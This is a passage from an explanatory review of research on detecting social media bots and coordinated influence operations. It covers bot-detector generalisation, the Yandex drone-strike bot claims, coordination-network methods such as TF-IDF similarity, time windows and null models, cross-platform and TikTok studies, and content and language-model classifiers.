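| twibot-2020 | Accounts connected to well-known users | 0.80 | 0.55 |
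| rtbust-2019 | Accounts that retweeted Italian tweets | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Seven of the ten datasets in this test gave results between 0.52 and 0.62. The other three shared accounts with other datasets or came from researchers who used similar methods. The forests used only four features: the numbers of followers, accounts followed, tweets and lists. A model with more features might have done better, although Hays and colleagues got similar results when they trained on one dataset and tested on another, using every feature the two had in common.

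More datasets of the same kind are unlikely to solve the problem. Hays and colleagues took spam accounts from seven datasets and found that they could usually tell which dataset an account came from by asking four questions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.75 against about 0.14 for guessing. If spammers differ that much between datasets, a detector trained on them mostly learns the features of those datasets. The labels are also doubtful, because people tend to think accounts they disagree with are bots.

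*Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that bot detectors still generalise poorly and that current public data are scarce. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided one dataset into ten communities and found that supervised detectors using the connections between accounts transferred poorly from one community to another. Adding a stage of training without labels helped.

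In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to fix the fault that Hays and colleagues identified. They trained a language model on 13 datasets and penalised it for keeping information that revealed which dataset an account came from. They also gave the model short summaries of each account's posts, which worked better than the posts themselves.

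They tested the model on two datasets that it had not seen. One was Fox-2023, which contains comparison accounts and accounts from a bot network run with language models. On it, four older types of model that used only profile information had macro-F1 scores between 0.23 and 0.36, worse than a coin toss. The new method reached 0.94. On TwiBot-2020, however, it reached only 0.77, with an accuracy of about 80%, compared with 82% for the question about verification. That comparison favours the question, which Hays and colleagues had derived from TwiBot-2020. It is also unclear how much of the remaining difficulty lies in the labels, and two test datasets are too few to show that the problem is solved.

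### Automated accounts and operation accounts

Even a perfect bot detector would not distinguish influence operations from harmless bots. Botometer's training data included 698 bots that openly declared themselves, such as accounts that post computer-generated art or announce world holidays, so the program was supposed to give high scores to harmless accounts like these. Yang and colleagues also noticed people misusing the scores to dismiss opponents as bots.

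The opposite error, missing an operation's accounts, matters more to an investigator. Many of these accounts are trolls or sockpuppets whose operators write the posts themselves, and a good bot detector should classify them as human. The three accounts that posed as Floridians in 2022 posted too little to stand out by volume. Yang and colleagues also describe a mixed case, in which a person writes like a regular user but controls many accounts with a script. They say such accounts tend to score around 0.5, where the detector is least certain.

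Bot scores have some value. Elmas found that accounts many people had checked on Botometer had higher scores than others, and that Twitter was more likely to suspend them. But Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, so this doesn't show that the score identified operations. People also checked few new accounts. Only 4.4% of the accounts they checked were 30 days old or younger, compared with 9.2% in a general sample of active accounts. An operation that uses new accounts, as the one suspected in Taiwan did, could easily escape this scrutiny.

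The best evidence often comes from comparing accounts. In the Taiwanese case, for example, the names of the Threads accounts look suspicious only when seen together. The Turkish bots, too, look suspicious only as a group. Botometer examined an account's 200 most recent tweets, so tweets the account had deleted did not affect the score. But someone who recorded the tweets as they appeared could see dozens of accounts posting and deleting the same slogan within a minute. Grouping accounts by similar actions uses this kind of evidence, and it can work whether people or programs run the accounts. This method may become more important as language models make bots' posts harder to tell from people's.

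### Did drone strikes silence Russian bots?

Claims about bots often reach the public with much weaker evidence than a detector's score. Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. Posts on X soon claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet in communities supporting Donald Trump, the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukrainian drones hit three of Russian tech giant Yandex’s data centers* that Ukraine's president made a similar claim.

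Most people who believed the claim pointed to a chart from the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, which showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4% of its recent peak. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* explains that the chart had nothing to do with social media accounts. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, which indexes web pages for its search engine and stops whenever Yandex goes offline. The mistake was easy to make because "bot" can mean either a crawler or a fake account. One post with 674,000 views put the Reform UK logo beside the chart, although the chart contained no data about the party.

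Graphika, a company that maps online communities, checked whether the accounts had gone quiet. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in its AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts. A week earlier, 1,037 accounts had published 42,040. The 4% fall was well within the normal range, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. A Czech member of the European Parliament had shared a chart showing a 56% fall in AfD activity, but the chart did not include a platform or source.

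Graphika's figures contradict the viral claim but do not rule out a smaller effect, because they cover whole communities, in which a few silent Russian accounts might not show. Tracking known networks is a better test. The monitoring company LetsData did this and found that the Russia-linked networks it follows had kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes (Vivdych, 2026).

*Did drone strikes on Yandex slow Russian bots?* (Vivdych, 2026) reports on a later Ukrainian study by CAT-UA. Pro-Kremlin messages on three of the five topics it tracked fell on 8 and 11 October, when the strikes halted two of the data centres. Graphika also saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities. But the outage disrupted services that ordinary Russians use, so genuine users may have posted less too, and message counts cannot distinguish them from fake accounts.

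Cyabra, an Israeli company that detects disinformation, had identified a network of accounts that posted about British politics. The accounts stopped posting for 16 days after Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, according to The Forward's *When Iran’s internet went down during its war with Israel*. This is stronger evidence than the Yandex chart, because Cyabra counted posts from accounts it had already linked to one another. The silence suggests that the operators depended on internet access in Iran, but it doesn't show that they worked for the state, since an internet shutdown would also have silenced private operators.

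## How can coordinated accounts be found without labelled examples?

A program can compare every pair of accounts in a collection in the way that exposed the Turkish bots. The method needs no examples of past operations because it relies on the assumption that people acting independently will seldom do the same unusual things. The program flags accounts that repeatedly match in this way as suspicious.

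### The standard method

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general version of the method that many later researchers have adapted. It has five steps:

1. The researcher collects posts, usually on one topic, and drops accounts with too little activity to compare.
2. The researcher picks a co-action that would be odd for independent users. This is a guess about how an operation works. If the aim might be to promote a website, the obvious choice is sharing the same link.
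3. A program records which accounts shared which items and computes how similar each pair of accounts is. These similarities become the ties of the coordination network.
4. The program removes weak ties, for example by keeping only the strongest 0.5%.
5. The accounts that still have ties fall into groups. In the simplest version, a group is any set of accounts connected directly or through one another. Other versions use community detection, which looks for sets of accounts with more ties among themselves than chance would produce.

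Somebody then has to read the posts, because the program cannot tell what a group wants.

The usual co-actions are sharing the same link, reposting the same post, using the same hashtags in the same order and posting nearly identical text. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (Weber and Neumann, 2021) adds mentions of the same account and replies within the same conversation, and connects co-actions with tactics. Mass reposting makes a message look popular, while many accounts replying in one conversation may be bullying someone. Most of these actions have equivalents on other platforms, such as a retweet on Twitter, a share on Facebook and a crosspost on Reddit.

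Copied text is the easiest kind of co-action to understand. After the 2020 US presidential election, a data scientist noticed a tweet from someone who said they were moving to Pakistan and divorcing their partner for voting for Joe Biden. Dozens of other accounts told much the same story with different destinations. The accounts were not automated, and Weber and Neumann could not tell whether they were part of an influence operation or repeating a running joke.

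Pacheco and colleagues tried five co-actions on Twitter data, with different settings for each.

| What accounts had in common | Tweets or records about | Minimum activity | Ties kept | Groups found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handles (account names) | Any subject, from Botometer's logs | 10 records | All | 7,879 accounts that had used one another's handles |
| Images | Protests in Hong Kong | 5 images | Strongest 1% | 315 accounts, in clusters for and against the protests |
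| Hashtag sequences | The 2018 US midterms | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags a day | All | 1,809 accounts with varied aims |
| Retweets | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | 10 retweets | Strongest 0.5% | Clusters for and against the organisation |
| Posting times | 25 cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Strongest 0.5% | Accounts talking up coin prices, along with spam and advertising |

Several of these groups were probably harmless. On one day in October 2018, the largest group with matching hashtags contained 404 accounts that had posted through Backfire Trump, an app that called for stricter gun laws by tweeting at the president after shootings. One of the smallest was a pair of accounts sharing a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare fund.

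Swapping handles is harder to explain innocently. A Twitter account can give up its handle, and another account can then take it. Independent users hardly ever do this, so Pacheco and colleagues kept every link between accounts that had used the same handle. In one cluster, six accounts passed around seven handles, some supporting Donald Trump and some opposing him, and seemed to be collecting money from both sides.

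Bot scores were also available for the suspected accounts in three of the five cases. In two of those, most of the coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans, so a bot detector would have missed them.

### Why a rare link counts for more than a popular one

Two accounts that both share the day's biggest news story have little in common. Most versions of the method therefore give each item a weight that falls as more accounts share it. The standard weighting, TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), comes from text search:

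weight of an item for an account = (times the account shared it) × ln(N / n)

Here N is the number of accounts in the collection and n is the number that shared the item. Each account becomes a list of weights, one per item, with zeros for items it never shared. Cosine similarity then compares two lists:

similarity = (sum of the products of the two accounts' weights) / (length of the first list × length of the second)

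The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Two accounts with no item in common score 0, and two that shared the same items in the same proportions score 1.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 accounts. One link is shared by 500 of them, and two others by 5 each. Accounts A and C both share the popular link, and each also shares a different rare one. If every link counts equally, their cosine similarity is 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.50, because each shares two links and they have one in common.

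With the weights, the popular link is worth ln(1000/500), or about 0.69, and each rare link ln(1000/5), or about 5.30. Only the popular link appears in both lists, so the products now sum to 0.69² ≈ 0.48. Each list has a length of √(0.69² + 5.30²) ≈ 5.34. The similarity is 0.48 / 5.34², or about 0.017, so the two accounts look almost unrelated. An account B with the same two links as A still has a similarity of 1 with A.

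Some researchers replace ln(N / n) with ln(1 + N / n), which leaves a small weight on an item that everybody shared. The similarity of A and C would then be about 0.041.

The weighting does not help when two accounts have each shared only the same popular link. Their lists then point the same way, so their similarity is 1 however low the link's weight. The first step requires a minimum level of activity partly to prevent this.

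### How close in time?

Two accounts that share a link within the same minute are more suspicious than two that share it within the same month. Researchers therefore often count a co-action only if both accounts acted within a set time window. Some divide the data into adjacent blocks of time, which can separate two posts made seconds apart on either side of a boundary. Others let the blocks overlap or open a new window at each action. Published window lengths range from one second to a week.

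Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, linked accounts that had reposted the same post within a set time window. They tested seven window lengths, from ten seconds to a day, on 14 campaigns from the collection that Seckin and colleagues built. Short windows gave the groups with the highest share of operation accounts, but not in every campaign. In the campaign tied to Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, groups made up mostly of operation accounts appeared in more than 80% of even the short windows. In the Armenian campaign and one of the Venezuelan ones, such groups almost never appeared in short windows. Longer windows caught slower operations but also drew in ordinary users who had reposted the same posts hours later.

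Panayiotou and colleagues found high precision for short windows, but they calculated it only for windows in which a group made up mostly of operation accounts had appeared. This leaves out the windows in which the method found nothing useful. Operation accounts also make up an unusually large share of the Egyptian and Emirati data, which makes such a group easier to find.

Overlapping the windows hardly changed precision or recall, although the test may understate the benefit. The method already merged each window with the next before looking for groups, which solves many of the boundary problems that overlap is meant to fix.

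The best window length therefore depends on the campaign, and the researchers could see this only because they had labels. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, avoid a fixed window. In their model every co-action counts, but it counts for less as the gap between the two accounts grows:

weight of one co-action = e^(−β × time gap) / (number of accounts that used the item − 1)

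The tie between two accounts is the sum of these weights over all the items they both used. The divisor discounts popular items, as TF-IDF does, and β sets how fast the evidence fades.

With an illustrative β of 0.1 per minute, two accounts sharing a link two minutes apart adds about 0.20 to their tie if five accounts shared the link in total, and about 0.0016 if 500 did. If five accounts shared it but the gap is an hour, the co-action adds about 0.0006.

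Iannucci and colleagues choose β separately for each type of action, so reposts can fade faster than hashtags. They take the value that divides the network most clearly into groups. This needs no labels, but the clearest division may not isolate an operation.

### How much similarity is too much?

After computing similarities between accounts, a researcher has to decide which ties to treat as evidence of coordination. In the early studies, researchers had no labelled accounts and wanted to avoid accusing ordinary users, so they kept only the strongest ties.

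Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, tested those choices on 49 million tweets from Twitter's archive, covering operations from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same measure on which Botometer scored 0.99. AUC measures how reliably a method ranks offending accounts above ordinary ones, and guessing scores 0.5. Unlike the area under the precision-recall curve, AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms where operation accounts are rare.

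With the thresholds from earlier papers, the average AUC for the five co-actions ranged from 0.47 to 0.61. Tuning the thresholds on the labelled accounts raised the range to 0.52 to 0.72, which is still unimpressive. The co-action that worked best varied by country.

Luceri and colleagues suggested filtering accounts instead of the ties between them. They calculated each account's eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account has ties to many well-connected accounts, and removed the accounts with low values. This can catch an operation account that slightly resembles dozens of others but closely matches none. With both methods tuned, filtering accounts gave precision 0.42 higher on average than filtering ties, at similar recall.

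Part of that gain may come from differences in how much the accounts had posted. The Cuban operation accounts had about 9,500 tweets each and the controls fewer than 50, so a measure that counts ties will score the operation accounts higher even if they coordinate with no one. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that differences in activity might separate the two groups.

A statistical null model addresses this directly by asking how similar two accounts would be if each had chosen its items at random. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, start from a list of every share, with the account in one column and the item in the other. Shuffling the item column leaves each account as active and each item as popular as before but breaks any connection between them. Their program approximates this by drawing items at random 100,000 times for each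 combination of activity levels. It then gives each pair of accounts a p-value:

p = (1 + number of random similarities at least as high as the real one) / (1 + number of draws)

A small p-value means that activity and popularity are unlikely to explain the resemblance.

In the Cuban data, two pairs of accounts both had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. That much similarity was unlikely to arise by chance for the less active pair (p < 0.01), but accounts as active as the other pair would usually be even more alike by chance (p > 0.9). Typical chance similarity rises from about 0.2 for accounts with ten hashtag uses to above 0.9 for accounts with 500. A fixed threshold would therefore flag many busy accounts that had done nothing unusual.

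Silva and colleagues tested the idea on nine campaigns. Their best variant had a mean AUC of about 0.75, but the AUC varied widely between campaigns. It was 1.00 for one Venezuelan campaign, 0.97 for the Cuban one and 0.34 for one of the Iranian ones. An AUC below 0.5 means that the controls looked more coordinated than the operation.

These scores cover only accounts with at least ten qualifying posts and ten distinct items that other accounts had also used, so they don't show how well the method detects less active accounts. That rule removed about half of the 9,822 operation accounts and 96% of the controls, which raised the share of operation accounts in the data from 6.5% to about half. The Cuban example is a strong argument for a null model, but Silva and colleagues did not run fixed thresholds on the same accounts, so the size of the gain remains unmeasured.

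The null model also ignores topics, so two people who care about the same cause will look more alike than they would if accounts chose at random, even if they have never heard of each other.

### One signal or several?

Operators do not all use the same tactics. Luceri and colleagues measured how many of each country's operation accounts appeared in each of their five networks and in a fused network, which links two accounts if any of the five does.

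| Network | Egypt and UAE | Cuba | Iran | Russia | China | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast retweets | 11% | 71% | 22% | 34% | 12% | 61% |
| Same retweets | 76% | 94% | 62% | 59% | 58% | 85% |
| Same links | 89% | 44% | 61% | 94% | 77% | 91% |
| Hashtag sequences | 70% | 82% | 25% | 60% | 17% | 38% |
| Similar text | 81% | 73% | 64% | 90% | 32% | 77% |
| Fused | 96% | 97% | 87% | 97% | 84% | 96% |

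A network built only from shared links would include 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones. These figures are best read as a ceiling on recall, because an account can appear in a network without being flagged. Ranking accounts by their centrality in the fused network gave an average AUC of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.76. A single type of co-action did better for some countries, but none did well everywhere.

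Linking accounts on any shared signal can connect nearly all of them to one another, which makes centrality a poor guide to who is coordinating. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) built fused networks for 26 campaigns that connected at least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts.

Iannucci and colleagues avoid this by building a multiplex network, which has a separate layer for each type of action, and searching for groups of accounts that are closely connected across the layers. They compared this model with 19 alternatives on the 26 campaigns in the Seckin collection. Their main measure was weighted precision, which they designed to reward large groups made up mostly of operation accounts. The multiplex model had the best average rank, 3.12, where 1 would mean first place in every campaign.

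The multiplex model's lead was small. A much simpler method that looks for accounts mentioning the same users within a short window came second, with an average rank of 3.38, and it came first when the researchers averaged the ranks over all six measures. The multiplex model has the practical advantage that the investigator does not have to guess which co-action to look for. The same simple method applied to links had an average rank of only 9.96, and a method based on shared retweets came last.

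The model also splits operations up. Its best group in a campaign was usually pure but contained only a small part of the operation, so an investigator would have to piece together the rest. Community detection assigns every account to a group, even accounts that coordinated with nobody, so the investigator also has to work out which groups matter.

Luceri and colleagues also tested what labels add. They turned each account's position in the fused network into a list of 128 numbers and trained a random forest on labelled accounts. AUC rose from 0.83 without labels to 0.94 with them, and F1 rose from 0.76 to 0.82. Both methods used the same evidence, so the improvement came from the labels and the trained model, not from analysing content. But the training and test accounts came from the same operations, so this tests how well the method finds the remaining members of an already discovered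 operation.

### The apps behind the posts

Accounts can also resemble one another in the software they use. Twitter's data used to name the app that had sent each tweet, such as Twitter's iPhone app or a custom tool for running hundreds of accounts. Such tools connect through the platform's API, and an operator has to authorise each account to use them.

Pote and colleagues examined the apps used in 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. After they removed rarely used and very common apps, 496 remained, used by 8,597 accounts. Some had names that imitated official software, such as "Twitter for I phone 0". Another copied the name Tweetbot but replaced a Latin letter with an identical-looking Greek one. Four apps tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency shared a pool of about a dozen accounts, and their activity rose and fell together hour by hour. The accounts retweeted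 real newspapers alongside invented local outlets such as TodayPittsburgh.

Forty-eight apps, each named "erased" plus a number, appeared in 12 campaigns from different countries. Pote and colleagues take this as a sign that a commercial service rented out the apps, though they could not confirm it. The names might instead be labels for apps that had since been deleted, in which case the shared prefix would mean little. Still, one of these apps, with the same number each time, appeared in about ten campaigns.

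To test whether shared apps help detection, the team compared two versions of an unsupervised method on the 26 labelled campaigns. One used five signals: shared hashtags, shared links, shared retweets, retweets of the same users and posting within the same half-hour. The other added shared apps.

For each signal, they shuffled the data 1,000 times and kept only the ties between accounts that were unlikely to arise by chance. They then counted how many signals connected each pair of accounts and scored each account by its highest count. An account that matched another on links, hashtags and apps would score at least 3.

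Five combined signals ranked accounts only slightly better than guessing in the typical campaign, with a median AUC of 0.56. Adding apps raised the median modestly, to 0.64, and improved the results for every campaign except the Cuban one.

This is far below the 0.83 that Luceri and colleagues reported, but the tests differ. Luceri and colleagues grouped campaigns by country and chose countries with large operations, while Pote and colleagues included campaigns with very few offending accounts, in one case only four. Pote and colleagues' shuffling also removes the advantage that very active accounts have. No published study has run both methods under the same conditions, so it is unclear how much of the gap each difference explains.

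Outsiders can no longer use the app signal on new posts because X has removed app names from its data. X can presumably still see which apps connect to its service.

### Coordination in video

On TikTok, reposts are rare and much of the message is in sound and pictures. In the study already mentioned, Luceri and colleagues applied the standard method to about 793,000 videos that 238,000 users posted about the US presidential election in August and September 2024. They connected accounts by hashtag sequences, posting times in five-minute blocks, the websites they linked to and several kinds of similar text. They then kept the most central accounts, usually the top 2%.

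The older signals worked best. In August, 68 accounts used identical hashtag sequences. Their names all began with the name of one presidential candidate, they posted within minutes of one another, and their videos carried the same watermark. More than a third of the videos had synthetic voices, of nine types. In September, the same signal revealed a cluster of 68 accounts that posted political clips on one half of the screen and unrelated footage, such as chocolate-making, on the other, possibly to hide the copying from TikTok's software.

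Links to the same websites identified 16 accounts in August and 33 in September that promoted a film about another candidate. Similar posting times identified more accounts from that network that had left out the link, as well as accounts selling merchandise to both parties and others pushing stock-market videos. Most of these accounts look inauthentic, but only some look like influence operations.

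Signals based on speech and interaction did not isolate coordinated accounts. The researchers transcribed the videos and compared the texts, but the resulting network stayed dense even under strict filters because thousands of users had reused the same clips of rallies and news broadcasts. Comments also looked alike when they responded to the same video. TikTok's Duet places a user's video beside someone else's, and Stitch plays a user's video after a clip from someone else's. Both features produced networks of people arguing with politicians, in which the researchers found no sign of coordination.

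The transcript failure shows how much the method depends on how people use the platform. Posting the same words as a stranger is unusual on Twitter but common on TikTok, where users often remix each other's videos. A null model that accounted for how often users reuse popular clips might make transcript similarity a useful signal, but Luceri and colleagues did not try one.

They also had no labelled accounts and relied on manual inspection as evidence. Inspection is convincing for clusters with matching names, watermarks and schedules, but it cannot show how many operations the method missed. Only a small fraction of the accounts they identified had been suspended or removed.

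*Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) reports similar difficulties with TikTok data about the European Parliament elections in Germany. Its method builds a network layer for each kind of similarity and looks for coordination within and across layers. TikTok's Research API did not supply the data for some of the most useful comparisons, and according to the paper, the results probably include many matches between users who never coordinated.

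### Links that cross platforms

An operation can spread one link over several platforms, and no single company would see the whole pattern. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) looked for this kind of activity in posts made in May and June 2024 about the US election. Their data came from 178,379 accounts on X, 15,537 Telegram channels and 6,137 Facebook pages and groups.

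Shared links are a natural way to look for coordination across platforms, because a web address is the same wherever somebody posts it. In one study, researchers expanded shortened links, dropped accounts that had shared fewer than ten different links, and compared the remaining accounts using TF-IDF weights and cosine similarity, both within and across platforms.

One research team had no labels for setting the thresholds, so they used the shape of the network. They raised the required similarity and centrality step by step and watched the density of the remaining groups, which is the share of possible ties that exist. They chose the point at which the density of the least dense group changed sharply, reasoning that accounts under common control should nearly all resemble one another.

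Most ties between platforms connected X with Telegram, while Facebook stayed largely separate. The coordinated accounts mainly shared partisan American sites, led by The Gateway Pundit. About 1% of the Telegram channels posted nearly half of all Telegram links to Russian state-affiliated media, more than 2,000 in total, and none of these channels had a known connection with a media organisation.

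Cinus and colleagues see signs of possible Russian interference here. The concentration is remarkable, but the links show only what the channels promoted, so a channel run by an enthusiast for Russian television would look the same as one run from Moscow.

The researchers compared texts only within each platform, because long Telegram messages and short X posts differ so much in length and style. They found 57 accounts this way on Telegram, 221 on X and 16 on Facebook. All 16 Facebook accounts belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network that does not hide the connection.

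The two searches hardly overlapped. Only 1.3% of the coordinated Telegram channels, 0.5% of the accounts on X and none of those on Facebook appeared in both the link results and the text results. Cinus and colleagues conclude that different networks use different tactics. One or both searches may also have picked up many accounts that had nothing to do with an operation, and there is no way to tell without labels.

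Using a single cut-off for the combined network is another weak point. Accounts on one platform may resemble one another more than accounts on another because of how people use the service. The cut-off would then flag too many accounts on the first platform and too few on the second, as Cinus and colleagues acknowledge. Testing for this on Facebook would now be difficult, because the team collected its Facebook posts through CrowdTangle, which has since closed.

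## How do content classifiers recognise an operation's posts?

A content classifier starts with posts that a platform has already tied to an operation and learns to find more like them. A coordination network shows which accounts act alike, but somebody then has to work out which of them belong to an operation. *Content-Based Features Predict Social Media Influence Operations* (Alizadeh, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) tested content classifiers on Chinese, Russian and Venezuelan campaigns aimed at the United States, and people who argue for content features usually cite it.

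Researchers chose to classify posts by content for practical reasons. Anyone can read what a public account posts. Every platform has posts, so a method that uses only posts could in principle transfer from Twitter to Reddit. It can also catch posts written by people, not just bots.

### What the classifier examines

In the study described in *Tracking Misinformation Campaigns in Real-Time Is Possible, Study Shows* (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2020), each example is a post together with the link it contains. The team reasoned that an operation needs heavy sharing to have any influence, so similar posts with links should keep appearing across platforms. This approach works better for operations that promote websites than for accounts that post only slogans or pictures.

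Twitter and Reddit had released about 7.2 million influence-operation posts, dating from late 2015 onward, from 8,000 accounts. The team compared these with posts by average Americans and by politically engaged ones, meaning people who followed at least five American politicians. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics had been collecting such comparison posts for years. Joshua Tucker, a co-author of the study, said the analysis would have been impossible without them.

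The program computes two kinds of feature for each post. Some describe the post itself, including its word count, emotional tone, time of posting and whether it links to a news site. The others, which the team called "metacontent", describe how the post relates to what everyone else was sharing at the time, including whether it links to one of the 25 political sites that trolls shared most.

Metacontent, such as the pairing of a link with a name, can make an ordinary-looking post stand out. Alizadeh, Buntain and colleagues give an example from 2016 in *Are Influence Campaigns Trolling Your Social Media Feeds?*. Many people share local news and may mention the mayor, but a troll might have shared the same story and mentioned Hillary Clinton. Few ordinary users put that link and that name together, though neither is odd by itself.

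The study uses "content-based" loosely, because its features include the time of a post, which is behavioural. Its scores therefore do not show how well a classifier could perform using words and links alone.

The team trained and tested the classifiers month by month. For each campaign, an algorithm used posts labelled as troll or ordinary to find combinations of feature values that separated the two, then classified posts that were not in its training data. Working by month is a sensible precaution because, if the troll posts came from 2016 and the ordinary ones from 2018, a classifier could score well just by detecting which year's news a post discussed.

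The team set the classifiers five tasks:

1. Tell a campaign's posts from ordinary ones.
2. Learn from one month's posts and find the campaign's posts in the next month.
3. Do the same for accounts that were not in the training data.
4. Learn from one of a platform's data releases and find the posts in another.
5. Learn from one platform and find the posts on another.

### How well it worked

Across 463 tests, the classifiers nearly always separated troll posts from ordinary ones. The macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 across campaigns and platforms, according to Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026), in *Beyond Content*. Alizadeh gave rough figures by country in an interview for *AI system detects posts by foreign ‘trolls’ on Facebook and Twitter*, without saying which measure he meant. Performance was close to 99% for Venezuela, 90% or 91% for China and around 85% for Russia. (Despite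 the headline, the study used no posts from Facebook.)

The posts that the system flagged generally did come from trolls, but it missed others. Precision was thus better than recall.

Results also varied by task. With fairly little information about a campaign, the classifiers could identify its posts in the next month, and they could find accounts that had never posted before. They did worse the further ahead they had to predict. The Reddit data used in the cross-platform test covered only Russian activity, so the test shows only that Russian trolls posted similar content on both sites.

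Martin Innes, a professor at Cardiff University who was not involved in the study, said it was perhaps to be expected that an algorithm could find similar content within a bounded dataset. He saw a gap between that and spotting live operations, and noted that the researchers acknowledged it.

### Features that stop working

No single set of features identified the posts of every campaign in every month. Venezuelan trolls were recognisable because they retweeted only certain people and topics. Russian trolls used unusual hashtags and links, and combined links with mentions in unusual ways. The features that identified Russian trolls also changed over time. In early 2016 the trolls often linked to far-right sites, which did not fit the rest of their posts. By early 2017 they were recognisable by the unusual way they linked to political sites, and their use of hashtags had fallen from its peak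 in late 2015 and early 2016.

Russian activity also became harder to find over time. Exposure by investigators may have forced the trolls to change tactics, but the trolls also seem to have posted less in 2018, which would have left the classifiers with fewer examples. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

A content classifier therefore needs a steady supply of recent posts from the campaign it is tracking. Cody Buntain, who also worked on the study, pointed out that banning accounts cuts off this supply and shows the operators which behaviour to avoid. He suggested isolating the accounts instead, so that the operators would think they were still reaching people. But genuine users flagged by mistake would not know to appeal.

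### Why mass-produced posts leave a trace

Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that an operation's posts resemble each other because of how the work is organised. To have influence, an operation must either say something new, which is easy to spot, or add a great deal to what people are already saying. The second option takes many low-skilled workers, who often live outside the target country and have to learn what a normal post looks like. This training and the fixed targets their managers probably measure them against both make their posts more alike.

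This is plausible, but the study analysed posts, not workplaces. If the theory is right, honest organisations that mass-produce posts, such as a charity whose staff use a template, would also have a recognisable style. The classifier would then be detecting organised writing, whether or not the writers are hiding who they are.

The theory also works less well for accounts that do not look political. Alizadeh said that some Russian trolls never discussed politics. They played hashtag games or shared links for downloading music, possibly to build an audience. Such posts are hard to identify individually because their content is ordinary.

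### From chosen features to embeddings

The researchers in 2020 had to guess which properties might matter. Many newer classifiers use text embeddings instead. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model produces for a piece of text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A classifier trained on embeddings can pick up patterns that nobody thought to count, but it is harder to see which patterns it uses.

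Embedding classifiers work well when accounts have written enough text. Schneider and colleagues trained classifiers to pick out 99 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency from 12,064 Reddit users. They shortened the ordinary users' histories to match those of the linked accounts, so that a classifier could not tell them apart by counting posts. The embedding classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.91 using everything the accounts had written, 0.90 using only each account's first 50 actions, and 0.74 using only the first three. Schneider and colleagues' own method, which learned from sequences of actions and ignored the text, did better at every length.

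An operation can also push one story in many different wordings, which a search for matching text would miss. Gerard, Hanley and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Narrative Divide*, dealt with this by grouping posts into narratives:

1. They removed links, hashtags and mentions from each post and computed an embedding of what was left.
2. A program grouped posts with similar embeddings, starting a new group whenever a post was too far from all the existing ones.
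3. Each account became a list of the narratives it had posted about. Rare narratives counted for more, under the same TF-IDF weighting that coordination networks use for shared links.
4. The program connected accounts with similar lists, and a classifier used the resulting network to judge which accounts belonged to the operation.

They tried this on one Chinese and one Iranian campaign from Seckin and colleagues' collection. The macro-F1 was 0.72 for China and 0.82 for Iran, compared with 0.58 and 0.65 for a network built directly from the similarity of individual posts, so grouping posts into narratives helped.

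A second version also tracked how similar accounts were from one period to the next, which raised the scores to 0.83 and 0.90. The extra information concerns timing, so the higher scores can't be attributed to content alone. The operation accounts in that collection also had longer histories, which could favour a method that rewards lasting similarity.

### Asking a language model

A language model can also judge posts directly. In the simplest approach, zero-shot prompting, the researcher describes the task but gives no labelled examples. Luceri, Boniardi and Ferrara (2023), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media*, asked Meta's Llama 2 whether individual tweets belonged to an influence campaign. It did no better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.47 and 0.50. The model flagged nearly everything when the prompt included a definition of an influence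 campaign, and almost nothing when it included one troll tweet and one ordinary tweet as examples.

The team then fine-tuned the model by training it further on labelled tweets. They split each campaign at its midpoint, trained on the earlier tweets and tested on the later ones, with no account appearing in both halves. They scored each account by averaging the model's outputs across its tweets, so an account with 30 of its 40 tweets flagged would score 0.75.

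This model had an average F1 of 0.93 for accounts, but its AUC was only 0.76. The F1 probably measures how well the model recognised ordinary accounts. Operation accounts made up at most a fifth of each test sample, and a program with the reported precision and recall on them would have an AUC above 0.9. If the F1 does describe ordinary accounts, a program that flagged nobody would average about 0.92, so the AUC is the more reliable measure.

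Later researchers applied stronger models to whole accounts. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Troll*, tested models on one Chinese and two Russian campaigns, with 358 troll accounts in all. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.52 without examples and 0.62 with five.

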